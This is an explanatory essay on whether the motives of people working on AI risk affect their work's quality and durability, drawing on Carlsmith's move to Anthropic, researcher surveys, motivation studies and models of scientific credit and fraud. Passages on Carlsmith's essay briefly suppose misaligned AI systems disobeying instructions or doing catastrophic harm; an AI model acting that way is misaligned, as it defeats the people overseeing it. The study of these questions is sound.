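# Whether the motives of people working on AI risk affect the quality and durability of their work

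## The question, the terms and the motives people report

AI risk work is research, policy, advocacy or funding that aims to lower the chance of artificial intelligence causing catastrophes, including human extinction. It includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, whereas capabilities research makes the systems more capable. Other AI risk work ranges from drafting regulations to protesting in the street. People take up this work out of concern for the outcome, curiosity, fear, guilt, loyalty to a group, a liking for money or status, or the wish to matter in history. People in the field have many opinions but little direct evidence about whether such motives affect how good the work is and how long people keep at it.

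AI safety is a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, the three best-known companies that both build advanced AI and study its dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute has about 75 people across both kinds of work, and the European AI Office has 50. Among the nonprofits, METR, which tests what AI models can do, has 31, and the protest group PauseAI has 20. University groups often have ten members or fewer, and many newcomers arrive through short fellowships that pair them with an experienced mentor. These figures are rough guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published output, and they are probably low. A reader noticed that each revision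 had also raised the figures for past years, which suggested an undercount of 50 to 100 per cent. Many people in the field came from effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good with given resources.

### Terms

A motive is whatever moves a person to act, which may differ from the reason the person gives. A theory of change is a stated chain of steps by which a piece of work should achieve its goal. For example, someone who builds tests for dangerous AI capabilities might say that a test will reveal a danger, the company will delay its release, and regulators will learn what to ask for next time. That theory could be sound or hopeless whether she is motivated by the goal, her salary, or the pleasure of a clever experiment.

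Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people do work because it interests or satisfies them, extrinsic when they do it for rewards such as pay, praise or rank, and prosocial when they do it to benefit others. Status is the esteem and deference a person gets from a group whose opinion matters to them. Identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group or holding a role. A sense of historical mission is the belief that one has a personal part in deciding how history turns out. One person can have all of these motives at once, and many probably do.

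Quality here means how far work is correct, well chosen and useful for its stated goal. The choice of question matters a lot, because even a flawless paper is poor AI risk work if its question makes no difference to the danger. Durability covers both how long a person keeps working effectively toward the goal and whether the goal stays the same. Burnout is lasting exhaustion, detachment and loss of effectiveness caused by work, and it cuts the effort short. Value drift is a change over time in what a person cares about, away from an earlier commitment. It can leave someone working as hard as ever in the same job but toward a different goal.

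People arguing about motives tend to conflate three questions: whether a claim is true, whether its author's motives make error more likely, and whether those motives will keep the author working. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no. A researcher motivated by fear may be right about the danger but choose a poor remedy and quit within two years. Another who enjoys the puzzles may work contentedly for a whole career on an unimportant problem.

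### Refuting a claim and discounting a judgement

In late 2025, Joe Carlsmith left a research job at a large funder of AI risk work to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. His essay explaining the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, shows why the first two questions need separate treatment. Readers can check its arguments but not some of the judgements in it, and his motives bear on the two very differently.

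Carlsmith raises an objection to his new job, which is that better instructions will not help much because most of the existential risk from misaligned AI comes from systems that disobey their instructions. He replies that a system could do catastrophic harm while obeying, just as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. He adds that there is a wide grey area between obeying and disobeying, and that the instructions also matter for other dangers, such as misuse by people who seek power. A reader can test each of these steps, but knowing about Carlsmith's new salary doesn't help, because the reply would be just as sound coming from an unpaid volunteer as from an employee with shares. Rejecting it because of who gains from it is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

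Carlsmith also holds that Anthropic is, on balance, good for the world. He argues that a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders cannot, and that these outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race between companies. He feels worse when he pictures the current landscape without Anthropic, but says he is less sure of his view than he would like to be. His conclusion rests on many small weightings that nobody else can reproduce, so a reader who relies on it is trusting the judgment of one well-informed person. His salary and shares therefore matter here, and Carlsmith himself lists them as a risk, along with the chance that the company turns out to be an echo chamber. He plans to live in a way that lets him afford to leave, and to stay in touch with people who see AI differently. In the discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why he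 was comfortable taking equity, since his own evaluation might one day suggest that further training or deployment was unsafe, and he would then stand to lose a great deal of money by reporting it.

Some invented numbers show how much a reader should discount an expert's verdict when the expert has a financial interest in it. Suppose a disinterested expert would call a company good for the world 80 per cent of the time if it is, and 20 per cent of the time if it is not. That verdict is four times as likely if the company is good, so a reader who began at even odds should become 80 per cent confident that it is. If the expert owns shares and the figures become 90 and 60, the ratio falls to one and a half, and the same reader should be only 60 per cent confident. If the incentive is strong enough to make the verdict favourable either way, the reader should stay at 50 per cent. The financial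 interest makes the testimony less informative, but it does not make it evidence for the opposite conclusion. Accusations about motive usually overreach by treating it as such evidence.

How much to discount someone's stated views also depends on which views their interests favor. Carlsmith writes that he is more worried about misalignment than the median view at Anthropic, as he sees it, and that he might push harder for regulation. His shares give him no reason to invent these views, but his standing among former colleagues might, so money is not the only interest to consider.

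Turning judgements into arguments is a better remedy than guessing how much to discount them. Carlsmith's old team at Open Philanthropy explicitly aimed to write reports that would let a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the staff either come round or point to the mistake. The team expected few people to do so but thought the possibility worth the effort. Much of the field works differently. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), which noted how heavily members rely on trust and reputation. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers closely before release, that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that people therefore avoided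 projects they did not expect to get through review. If this one anonymous account is accurate, outsiders can check the papers that appear but not the choice of what to study, which matters just as much to quality.

### What people say moves them

When people who work on AI risk explain their motives in public, they mostly talk about curiosity, the stakes and other people. Some enjoy mathematics or programming and have found a part of the problem that needs it. Others feel the stakes personally, because they fear death or strongly want a good future. The social rewards are company, teamwork and recognition. One researcher, partly joking, attributed their motivation 5 per cent to the stakes, 45 per cent to curiosity and 50 per cent to status, then gave a more useful answer in which different motives matter at different times. When they take the large view, they are motivated by the importance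 of the research. On an ordinary day, they work because they have already decided to do this research. When their motivation occasionally collapses, it helps to think about the stakes and remember that people they respect call the work important. If that pattern is common, asking for someone's "main" motive is slightly confused, because different motives may lead them to choose a project, work on it each day and recover from a bad month.

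The mix of motives varies a good deal between people. For some, the work is more fun than any other job, with clever colleagues, constant competition and always something to learn. For others, it is closer to a burden. A campaigner may much prefer the software business that pays the bills, but keep lobbying because they feel so responsible that a clumsy email to a politician seems to endanger other people's lives. Both kinds of people will truthfully give concern about AI as their reason.

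People also report less flattering motives, though more rarely. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, a pseudonymous newcomer describes wanting more people to work on a neglected problem while "some selfish, not-too-bright, vain part of me" saw them as competition. This small confession is informative because wanting the problem solved and wanting to be the one who solves it call for opposite feelings about more people joining the work.

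Other people accept the argument and feel nothing. *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety*, a short note on a personal wiki, describes members of the rationalist community, an online circle devoted to clear reasoning, who believe in the danger and do nothing about it. They have respectable excuses, such as that the work is not their comparative advantage or that the problem looks impossible. The note's author thinks that something beyond belief must tip a person into acting, but cannot name it. One plausible guess in circulation is that people who can consider a horrible hypothetical without distress are more likely to reach the conclusion, and also more likely to set it aside afterwards.

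Some enthusiasts deliberately try to supply the missing feeling. They dwell on how much AI could change, which revives childhood hopes of saving the world that had shrunk during years of work on poverty or farm animals. They point out that a well-aligned superintelligence might fix the other problems too, so nobody need grieve over the causes they set aside. They also find motivation in protecting their own families along with everyone else, and feel awe at helping to make something wiser and kinder than human beings. Critics are suspicious, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important cause were also the most consoling one. Defenders reply that these thoughts help motivate people who have already chosen the cause on other grounds. That is fair up to a point, but it depends on people keeping what cheers them separate from what convinces them, which they fail to do in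 motivated reasoning, when wanting a conclusion makes them more likely to accept it.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, gives the fullest account of the gap between accepting an argument and feeling its force. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, he recalled reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the loss of control over advanced AI. He followed the argument but carried on with his research, content with its direction and "somehow looking the other way". ChatGPT's performance changed his mind, cutting his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He then found the conclusion painful because he had built his career and identity on contributing something good. He also writes that his grandchild,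 then 20 months old, was often in his thoughts. His account shows both concern for others and a wish to think well of himself, and for years that wish made it harder for him to see the danger.

*Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* describes the opposite conversion. The writer, who had once considered a career in AI safety, attributes most of their earlier belief to the biases of misleading language, anchoring on unjustified probabilities and "self-aggrandizing motivated reasoning". The distinction between claims and judgements applies here too, because the writer's bad reasons for believing in the risk do not show that the risk is small. The writer argues separately that AI safety work almost certainly achieves nothing, with a probability of success below 10⁻⁵⁰. That argument has to be judged on its own merits, and the writer calls the defence of the number a very rough draft.

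### What surveys have measured

Surveys of AI experts usually cover their beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for example, asked 111 of them about their familiarity with safety research and their reactions to its arguments, but not about their reasons for doing the work. The closest anyone has come to measuring motives is AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), which covered about 125 alignment researchers and 250 people active in effective altruism. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research itself, recruited almost all the respondents through posts on two forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The surveys used standard questionnaires on personality, moral values, risk-taking and patience.

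Alignment researchers scored high on compassion as a moral value, though clearly lower than effective altruists, and scored higher than them on liberty. They were also less agreeable than effective altruists, and did not differ reliably from the general population on that trait. These results are consistent with prosocial motives being real but mattering less among technical researchers than in the effective altruism movement, which many of them came from. They don't establish this, because a person can value compassion and still choose the work for its puzzles. The only direct evidence on motive is second-hand and concerns how researchers see their colleagues. According to a language model's summary of their written answers, respondents described the typical alignment researcher as combining ambition with intrinsic motivation.

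AE Studio also found that both groups were more neurotic, meaning more sensitive to negative emotion, than the general population, and suggested that this may be part of what draws people to such causes. *EA Survey personality traits in the EA community*, which reports on a separate survey of the movement, found that effective altruists tended toward lower neuroticism. The two surveys used different samples and questionnaires, and the second did not single out alignment researchers, so the conflicting results don't establish whether alignment researchers are unusually neurotic. Neither result is firm enough to support a theory that anxiety draws people to the work.

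### The limits of self-report

People may not know their own motives. Bengio could describe looking the other way only after he had stopped, and he expects that biases still affect his thinking. A motive that steers attention is hard to notice because it also steers attention away from itself. Sincere people can therefore give an incomplete account of their motives, so a critic who shows that someone's stated motive is incomplete has not shown that the person lied.

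Some motives are also easier to admit than others. Concern for humanity is safe to declare in front of future employers and funders, who may well be reading in a field this small. Admitting a taste for rank is riskier, which is probably one reason the confession about competition was made under a pseudonym. Anonymity should help, and AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers*, the public call for participants, promised it, but the published results cover traits and opinions rather than motives. People may also sometimes overstate their less noble motives, because in a community that admires candour about one's own failings, a rueful joke about wanting status can raise a person's standing.

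The hardest gap to repair is the absence of people who left the field. AE Studio recruited through two forums that such people may well stop reading, and it offered its charity donation only for alignment researchers with current grant funding and effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a cause. Someone who had burned out, lost faith or found something better to do was less likely to see the call and had less reason to answer it. The EA Survey has a similar problem. In the discussion of the survey, its researchers conceded that they could not tell whether the movement attracts calm people or loses anxious ones without following people over the years. Suppose a hundred people join out of fear and a hundred out of curiosity, and five years later thirty of the fearful and sixty of the curious remain. In a survey of those ninety, a third would report fear, the same share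 as if thirty fearful and sixty curious people had joined and nobody had left.

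## What studies of other workers show about motives, quality and persistence

Surveying AI risk workers only once cannot show whose effort lasts. Researchers have followed people in other occupations over time, including army officers and industrial scientists, and have pooled more than a hundred studies of how enjoyment relates to performance. Much of this research builds on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed to explain why people keep doing some activities and drop others.

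### Self-determination theory

According to Deci and Ryan, people need to act by their own choice, to feel competent and to feel connected to others, and they keep up activities that meet these needs without needing rewards or threats. Deci and Ryan place motives on a scale that runs from acting only because someone else controls the reward or punishment to acting because one enjoys the activity. In the middle of the scale, people pursue goals that they have adopted as their own to varying degrees.

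A researcher may find safety tests tedious but run them because she thinks they could prevent a disaster. Psychologists call this kind of motive identified regulation. It is technically extrinsic, but nobody is making her run the tests, and it falls well along the scale from controlled to autonomous motivation. Most studies measure enjoyment, so their results may not hold for people who work out of concern.

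Deci and Ryan's best-known prediction, the undermining effect, is that paying people for something they already enjoy makes them enjoy it less, because it feels less like their own choice. The usual test is to pay people for an enjoyable task, stop paying, leave them alone with it and time how long they continue. In pooled experiments, that time fell by about 0.4 standard deviations when people expected the reward, and showed no clear drop when the reward was a surprise. The drop was about half as large when people were rewarded for doing well as when they were rewarded for merely finishing (0.24 against 0.48). That fits the theory, since people rewarded for good work also learn that they are competent.

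Gerhart and Ledford (2013), in *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, call the worry "more smoke than fire". Their doubt is reasonable partly because the experiments mostly use tasks people already like, whereas most jobs have dull stretches and employers keep paying. A reward can also lower interest while raising output. Suppose a bonus adds ten units of output and the loss of enjoyment takes away four. Output rises by six while the bonus lasts, then falls to four below where it started when the bonus ends. People on temporary grants have more reason than most to worry about that drop.

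### Better work or more work

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, pooled 183 samples totaling 212,468 people in schools, workplaces and physical activities such as sport. Quality meant performance judged against a standard, such as the merit of a research proposal, and quantity meant performance that was counted, such as the number of problems solved. After correcting for imprecise measurement, they found that intrinsic motivation correlated at 0.35 with quality and 0.26 with quantity, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

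A correlation of 0.35 means that interest leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the more interested half of a group has about a 61 per cent chance of being in the better-performing half, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

Financial incentives predicted quantity better than quality. Cerasoli and colleagues took figures on incentives from an earlier meta-analysis and entered incentives and intrinsic motivation in one regression. For quality, intrinsic motivation had a weight of 0.35 and incentives 0.06. For quantity, incentives had the larger weight, 0.33 against 0.24. On these numbers, paying researchers by the paper should produce more papers but do little to improve their quality.

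I̶t is worth being cautious about the contrast, because the two kinds of study used different yardsticks.

Studies of quality relied far more on people's judgement (the correlation across samples was 0.60), and intrinsic motivation correlated more strongly with judged performance (0.39) than with objective measures (0.26). Some of the apparent link between motivation and quality may therefore come from supervisors rating keen employees highly, or from keen employees overrating themselves.

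The samples are also a poor match for professional research. More than half of the people came from one school study, and only 13,583 were in workplace samples. Most of the studies measured interest and performance without changing either, so people may have enjoyed the work because they did it well. Only five experiments deliberately raised or lowered people's intrinsic motivation, too few for a separate analysis.

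Cerasoli and colleagues also compared rewards that depend directly on performance, such as a sales commission, with rewards tied to it more loosely, such as a base salary. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance at 0.30 under direct rewards and at 0.45 under loose ones, though the second figure comes from only eight samples. Their explanation is that a clear reward gives everyone a reason to perform, so differences in interest matter less. That could happen even if the reward didn't reduce anyone's interest. Average interest was also much lower in samples with direct rewards, but this comparison covers only 13 samples of different people doing different things, and employers may well attach bonuses to jobs that few people enjoy.

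Burton and colleagues (2006), cited in passing in the review by Cerasoli and colleagues, found that identified regulation was more strongly related to performance than intrinsic motivation was. This is the most encouraging finding in the review for people who work out of concern.

### Scientists and their patents

Industrial researchers resemble AI risk researchers more than schoolchildren do. Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick*, studied 1,707 people with doctorates who did research or development for private companies in the United States. In 2001 these scientists and engineers rated the importance of seven features of a job on a scale from 1 to 4. In 2003 they reported how many patent applications had named them as inventors over the previous five years.

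The table shows how the number of applications differed for a scientist whose rating was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for field, experience, quality of doctoral programme and several other factors. The first two figures are Sauermann and Cohen's own, and the others were calculated from their coefficients in the same way. Chance could easily account for the figures on advancement, society and job security.

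| What the scientist rated as more important | Difference in patent applications |
|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge and independence | 19% more |
| Salary | 16% more |
| Opportunities for advancement | 4% more |
| Contribution to society | Almost none |
| Job security | 6% fewer |
| Responsibility | 11% fewer |

Longer hours do not explain these differences. Sauermann and Cohen's model predicts 87 per cent more patent applications at 59 hours a week than at 40, but controlling for hours barely changed the estimated links between motives and patenting. They conclude that motives mainly affect the kind of effort people make, such as which projects they pick and how intensely they think. They inferred this by elimination, since the survey did not record project choice. The scientists who most wanted responsibility worked longer hours than others but patented less, perhaps because they spent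 the extra time on management.

The result for contribution to society does not support the idea that good intentions improve research, but patents may be the wrong measure. Companies patent things they hope to sell, and a scientist who cares about society might choose projects that yield few patents.

Much of the link between wanting money and patenting seems to come from differences between companies, which may include how they pay their inventors. When Sauermann and Cohen compared scientists within the same company, the coefficient for the salary motive fell by nearly half, while the one for challenge and independence fell by about a sixth.

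Successful inventions could also have given the scientists their taste for challenge, since roughly half of the five years of patents came before the 2001 questionnaire. However, 77 per cent of them gave challenge the same score in both years, and changes in their motives were unrelated to their patent output.

Sauermann and Cohen also found that the effects varied with the kind of motive in an earlier version of the research, which used data on more than 11,000 industrial scientists and engineers. Sauermann later compared startups with established companies, using data on over 10,000 research employees. Startup employees cared less about salary and job security and more about independence and responsibility, and they produced more patents. Their motives, especially their willingness to bear risk, explained part of the difference. Sauermann worked on all three analyses, and none of them changed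 anyone's motives, so they are weaker evidence than independent replications or experiments would be.

### Mixed motives at West Point

In *Multiple types of motives don't multiply the motivation of West Point cadets* (2014), Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues tested the common assumption that two motives are better than one. They followed 11,320 cadets at the American military academy over ten years. The cadets rated how much various motives had influenced their decision to attend. Some motives were internal to military service, such as wanting to become a good leader, and others were instrumental, such as wanting a better-paid career. The researchers then checked who became an officer, who stayed beyond the compulsory five years and who was in line for early promotion.

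Wrzesniewski and colleagues found that cadets' internal motives predicted success on every outcome, but less strongly when the cadets also had instrumental motives. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mixed Motives May Mess Up Motivation* reports that cadets with strong motives of both kinds were less likely to graduate and, if they became officers, less likely to serve beyond five years.

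To model this pattern, suppose that a cadet's chance of staying rises with bI + cN − dIN, where I is the strength of internal motives, N is the strength of instrumental motives such as career prospects, and d is positive. One more unit of internal motivation then adds b − dN to this sum, an amount that shrinks as instrumental motives grow. One more unit of instrumental motivation adds c − dI, so it would help the cadets with the strongest internal motives least, or harm them most.

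Wrzesniewski and colleagues suggest that attention to the rewards weakens commitment to the activity. Another explanation is that ambitious officers have better offers elsewhere. Someone who went to West Point partly for a good career may serve the five years with undiminished enthusiasm and then leave for a company that pays more. This would explain early departure better than failure to graduate. The cadets were not randomly assigned their motives, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

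Internal motives need not involve enjoyment. *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation* (2019), a chapter extending earlier work by Schwartz and Wrzesniewski, reserves the word "intrinsic" for the pleasure of an activity and uses "internal" for consequences closely tied to it. In *Success and the single passion*, Wrzesniewski told the Yale Alumni Magazine that the lesson was not as simple as "Love what you do". By this definition, wanting to prevent a catastrophe is internal to AI safety research even when the research is miserable. Wanting status is instrumental, and Wrzesniewski and colleagues give the example of scientists who pursue promotions or status instead of discoveries.

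### Wanting to help other people

The best experimental evidence on prosocial motives comes from fundraisers. In *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant et al., 2007), one group of callers met a person who had benefited from the money they raised, a second group read and discussed a letter from him, and a third had no contact with him. A month later, the callers who had met him were more persistent and performed better than both other groups. Because the researchers controlled who met him, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the cadets' ratings or the scientists' patents. But the experiment only varied contact with a beneficiary, so it doesn't show whether people who start out more altruistic do better.

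Enjoyment and concern for others may also strengthen each other. Adam Grant reported this pattern in a 2008 study of firefighters and fundraisers. Enjoyment alone was weakly related to performance in that study. Cerasoli and colleagues list correlations of 0.19 and 0.10 for one sample of 140 people. Grant and Berry (2012) offer an explanation based on two field studies and a laboratory experiment. Employees who want to help others try harder to see other people's points of view, and this directs their interest toward ideas that are useful as well as novel.

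Concern for others might also compensate for a lack of interest. Among factory workers in Mexico, the wish to support a family helped to sustain performance when the work didn't interest them. If the same is true in AI risk research, a researcher who is worried but bored may do better than one would expect from the idea that the two motives reinforce each other.

### What carries over to AI risk work

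Fundraisers learn at once when they have won a donation, and industrial scientists can count their patents, but someone working to prevent an AI catastrophe may never find out whether the work helped. The people it is meant to protect cannot thank them in person either. This lack of feedback is a concern because, according to self-determination theory, people need to feel competent. Without evidence that the danger has fallen, people working on AI risk may look for that feeling in citations, praise from colleagues or a neat solution to a smaller problem.

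Motives could matter more when feedback is poor. Sauermann and Cohen argue that managers leave many decisions to researchers because inventive effort is hard to observe and the researchers often know more about the problem. AI risk researchers whose managers face the same limits have the same freedom, so their motives can affect what they choose. But the uncertainty also weakens the connection between effort and results, which would make those effects harder to detect.

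Correlations found in broad samples may be weaker in a small field whose members chose to join it. If nearly everyone in the field finds the work interesting, differences in interest can explain less of the variation in quality. If interest varies half as much among AI risk researchers as in the groups that Cerasoli and colleagues pooled, a correlation of 0.35 between interest and quality would fall to about 0.18 under standard statistical assumptions. Interest could still strongly affect who enters the field, even if it had little effect on who does best in it.

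The outcomes also differ. Supervisors' ratings may not reflect a badly chosen question, and an officer's length of service in the army does not show whether his or her goals stayed the same. Persistence can even reduce quality if a researcher continues with an approach she should have abandoned.

### Predictions for four researchers

According to self-determination theory, a researcher motivated by concern about AI risk should persist in the work if she has adopted the goal as her own. The West Point results also suggest that she would persist, since preventing harm is an internal motive. Grant and colleagues' experiment suggests that she would benefit from contact with people who use her work, such as engineers who apply a safety test. Sauermann and Cohen's results give no reason to expect her to produce more, and Cerasoli and colleagues' figures on enjoyment are hardly relevant to her unless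 she also enjoys the work.

Interest has the best record on quality. Cerasoli and colleagues' results suggest that a curious researcher would do better at careful, complex work, and Sauermann and Cohen's suggest that she would also do better at invention. She should also keep going when the rewards stop. Her weakness is choosing problems, because Grant and Berry's findings imply that interest alone may lead her to ideas that are new but not useful.

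None of these studies measured the desire for rank very well. The closest items in Sauermann and Cohen's survey are advancement, which made no clear difference to patents, and responsibility, which was associated with longer hours and fewer patents. Cerasoli and colleagues' regression suggests that a researcher who responds to promotions and prizes will produce more work, but not much better work. The West Point evidence suggests she would also be more likely to leave.

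The predicted effect of mixed motives depends on which motives are combined. Grant's research suggests that people motivated by both interest and concern will do better work and persist longer. Concern combined with a desire for rank looks worse, since the West Point cadets with strong internal motives had the most to lose from adding external ones. It is harder to predict how the researcher who half-jokingly credited curiosity and status in nearly equal parts will do. Sauermann and Cohen found that the motives of challenge and salary were each associated with more patents, but they did not test whether the two work well together, and they did not measure status.

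## Whether selfish motives can still produce good research

Studies of scientists, cadets and fundraisers compare individuals, but in a research field the best thing for one person to work on depends on what everyone else is doing. Some philosophers of science have therefore argued that ambition can be useful, because people who compete for recognition may spread out over more ideas than people who each follow the evidence. Their case rests mostly on mathematical models and a few historical examples, so it can show that selfish motives could help a field, but not how often they do.

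### The race to be first

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A rival who finishes a week later gets very little, even if her work was just as good. The sociologist Robert Merton explained this custom, known as the priority rule, by saying that scientists regard a discovery as the property of the person who made it. But the owner gets recognition only by giving the discovery away, so even a thoroughly selfish scientist has a reason to publish.

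In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) defends the rule as a way of distributing researchers among projects. He argues that it works especially well when any success after the first adds little benefit to society. For example, once one team has found the structure of a molecule, finding it again is of little use, and a generous prize for second place would encourage people to duplicate each other's work.

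Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains how self-interest could distribute researchers well across methods. He imagines chemists trying to work out the structure of an important molecule. Each has a better chance with X-ray photographs than with guesswork and toy models, so in a community of high-minded chemists everyone chooses the photographs. But only the models would have worked, so they never find the answer. The chemists in a neighbouring country just want to win a prize. Some of them notice how many others are using photographs and try the models instead.

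Kitcher also gives a real case in which geology benefited from a few people's stubborn support for an unpopular idea. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher doesn't claim that they wanted fame, though, and he lists perseverance and loyalty among the other traits that can keep people working on a neglected idea.

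### Six researchers and two approaches

To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose six researchers want to find a reliable way to detect deception by AI systems and can choose between two approaches. If n people work on an approach, its probability of success is 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for approach A and 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for approach B. The first person on A raises its chance of success to 0.3, half its ceiling of 0.6, and each further person closes half of the remaining gap.

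Suppose approaches A and B succeed independently, with probabilities a and b that everyone knows. Each successful approach earns one unit of credit, which the people who worked on it share equally. The chance that at least one approach succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one approach succeeds | Credit each person on A expects | Credit each person on B expects |
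|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.591 | 0.098 | none |
| 5 | 1 | 0.644 | 0.116 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.661 | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.650 | 0.175 | 0.088 |

If everyone joins the approach with the better prospects, all six researchers work on A and the group has a 0.591 chance of success. Knowing where the others are doesn't help if each researcher only wants to be on the approach that finds the answer. Each would stay on A, because switching to work alone would cut that chance from 0.591 to 0.15.

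A researcher who wants credit instead compares her own expected share on A and B. She expects a sixth of 0.591, or 0.098, if she stays on A, and 0.15 if she works on B alone. She moves, and the group's chance of success rises to 0.644. Nobody follows her, because each of the five people left on A expects 0.116 and would get slightly less, 0.113, as the second person on B. She doesn't go back either, since her share would fall to 0.098. The split of five and one is therefore stable, and credit seekers reach it from any other starting point. If they began with four on A and two on B, for example, one of the two on B would gain by moving to A.

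The best split is four and two, which gives the group a 0.661 chance. Self-interest achieves about three-quarters of the possible improvement over having all six people on one approach. Kitcher's rule of thumb, that credit seekers would divide in proportion to the ceilings of the two approaches, would predict exactly four and two here. But the rule applies only when a few people can bring an approach close to its ceiling, and two people bring B only three-quarters of the way.

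Researchers who care about the group's chance of success, and are willing to take the less promising approach themselves, would do better still. The first person to leave A raises that chance from 0.591 to 0.644 and the second raises it to 0.661, but a third would lower it to 0.650, so they would stop with four people on A and two on the other approach. The credit seekers in this example still do better than people who want the truth but ignore what their colleagues are doing. Effective altruists deliberately try to spread out in this way when they advise each other to favour neglected problems.

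Small changes to the figures can make the result better or worse. If a famous researcher on A took half of its credit, the other four people on A would expect only 0.073 each. One of them would then move to B, so the unfair credit would bring the group to the ideal split of four and two. But if B's ceiling were 0.18 instead of 0.3, a person working on B alone would expect 0.09, less than the 0.098 she gets on A. All six people would stay on A, even though a split of four and two would raise the group's chance from 0.591 to 0.622.

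Kitcher found that credit seekers can also fail to switch to an approach that needs several people before it has much chance of working, because the first person to switch gains almost nothing. His remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole team at once. He counts this in favour of some local autocracy, although the head must still see some advantage in moving.

The wish for credit might also make people work harder. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built an economic model to assess whether it increases effort and improves the division of labour. He reached mixed conclusions, according to the summary of his talk *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science* (2016).

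### Whether truth-seekers are more honest

Merton and other sociologists also blamed scientific fraud on the race for credit. Reformers have responded by trying to make scientists care more about getting things right. W. E. B. Du Bois had argued in 1898 that the discovery of truth should be the only aim of science. In *On fraud*, Bright (2016) used a model to argue that making scientists care more about the truth could lead to more fraud.

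In Bright's model, each scientist investigates the same question, gets a private result and announces an answer, which need not match the result. The community then accepts an answer by something like a vote. A credit seeker wants the community to accept whatever answer she announced, while a truth seeker wants it to accept the true answer, even if she announced the false one. Bright says that a scientist has an incentive to commit fraud if announcing something other than her result would serve her goal better.

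Suppose three scientists study a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. The third scientist's result is "no", but she distrusts her experiment and thinks the true answer is "yes". If she expects her colleagues to disagree with each other, she expects her announcement to decide the answer. A credit seeker in her position would get credit whichever answer she gave, so even a small risk of punishment would keep her honest. A truth seeker wants the group to accept the answer she believes, so she has a reason to announce "yes" despite her result, which Bright calls a noble lie.

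If she expects both colleagues to announce "yes", her own announcement cannot change the outcome. A truth seeker then has no reason to lie, but a credit seeker would lie to join the winning side.

Caring about truth removes the temptation to lie when the lie would make little difference, but can create it when the lie would decide what everyone believes. Bright concludes that influential scientists are the most likely to feel this temptation. He also proves that scientists who want both truth and credit have reason to lie in more situations than those who want only truth. The problem disappears if truth seekers have complete confidence in their own results, but he doesn't recommend that, because they would then ignore contrary evidence from everyone else.

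Someone working on AI risk could easily face such a choice. A researcher convinced that a new model is dangerous might get a reassuring test result just before a regulator decides whether to allow the model's release. If she suspects that the test missed something, her concern for the public gives her a reason to withhold the result. A colleague who only wants a publication has less reason to withhold it. Someone who believes that a safety-minded company must stay ahead of its rivals could likewise be tempted to withhold an alarming result.

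Bright's model compares the situations in which lying would serve a scientist's aims, but it can't show how often scientists face them. He accepts that without knowing this, nobody can predict whether a change of motives would reduce fraud. His historical example is the makers of scientific atlases in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, who drew idealised specimens so that readers would not mistake one plant's quirks for features of its species. But they did this openly, so they are weak evidence that concern for truth leads people to deceive. The model also leaves out people who refuse to lie even for a good cause. Bright does think that credit can do harm, and in *Why Do Scientists Lie?* (2021) he argues that some of the institutions that make science successful also encourage fraud.

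### Where the argument fails for AI risk

Kitcher's credit seekers are useful because they can get credit only by solving the problem. AI risk researchers can get it in other ways, since machine-learning academics, funders and companies all have their own ideas of what deserves credit. The philosopher Carole Lee argues that theories of credit need to account for the structure and status systems of different scholarly networks. In the example of the six researchers, suppose that success on A earns twice as much credit as success on B because A produces more impressive papers. Each of the six on A would then expect 0.197, compared with 0.15 on B, so nobody would move and the benefit of self-interest would disappear.

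Credit may also go to the wrong people. Rubin and Schneider (2020) argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that the priority rule can disadvantage already marginalised groups because of how news travels through a scientific community. A small field that relies heavily on personal reputation may have the same problem. If newcomers expect better-connected colleagues to get the credit for their ideas, the hope of credit gives them less reason to pursue those ideas.

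Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. When he turns from research methods to rival theories, he similarly assumes that only a true theory can overcome all its difficulties. But a safety method could pass every test that researchers have and still fail on a more capable system. Its inventors would already have received credit for solving the problem, and others might stop looking for a solution.

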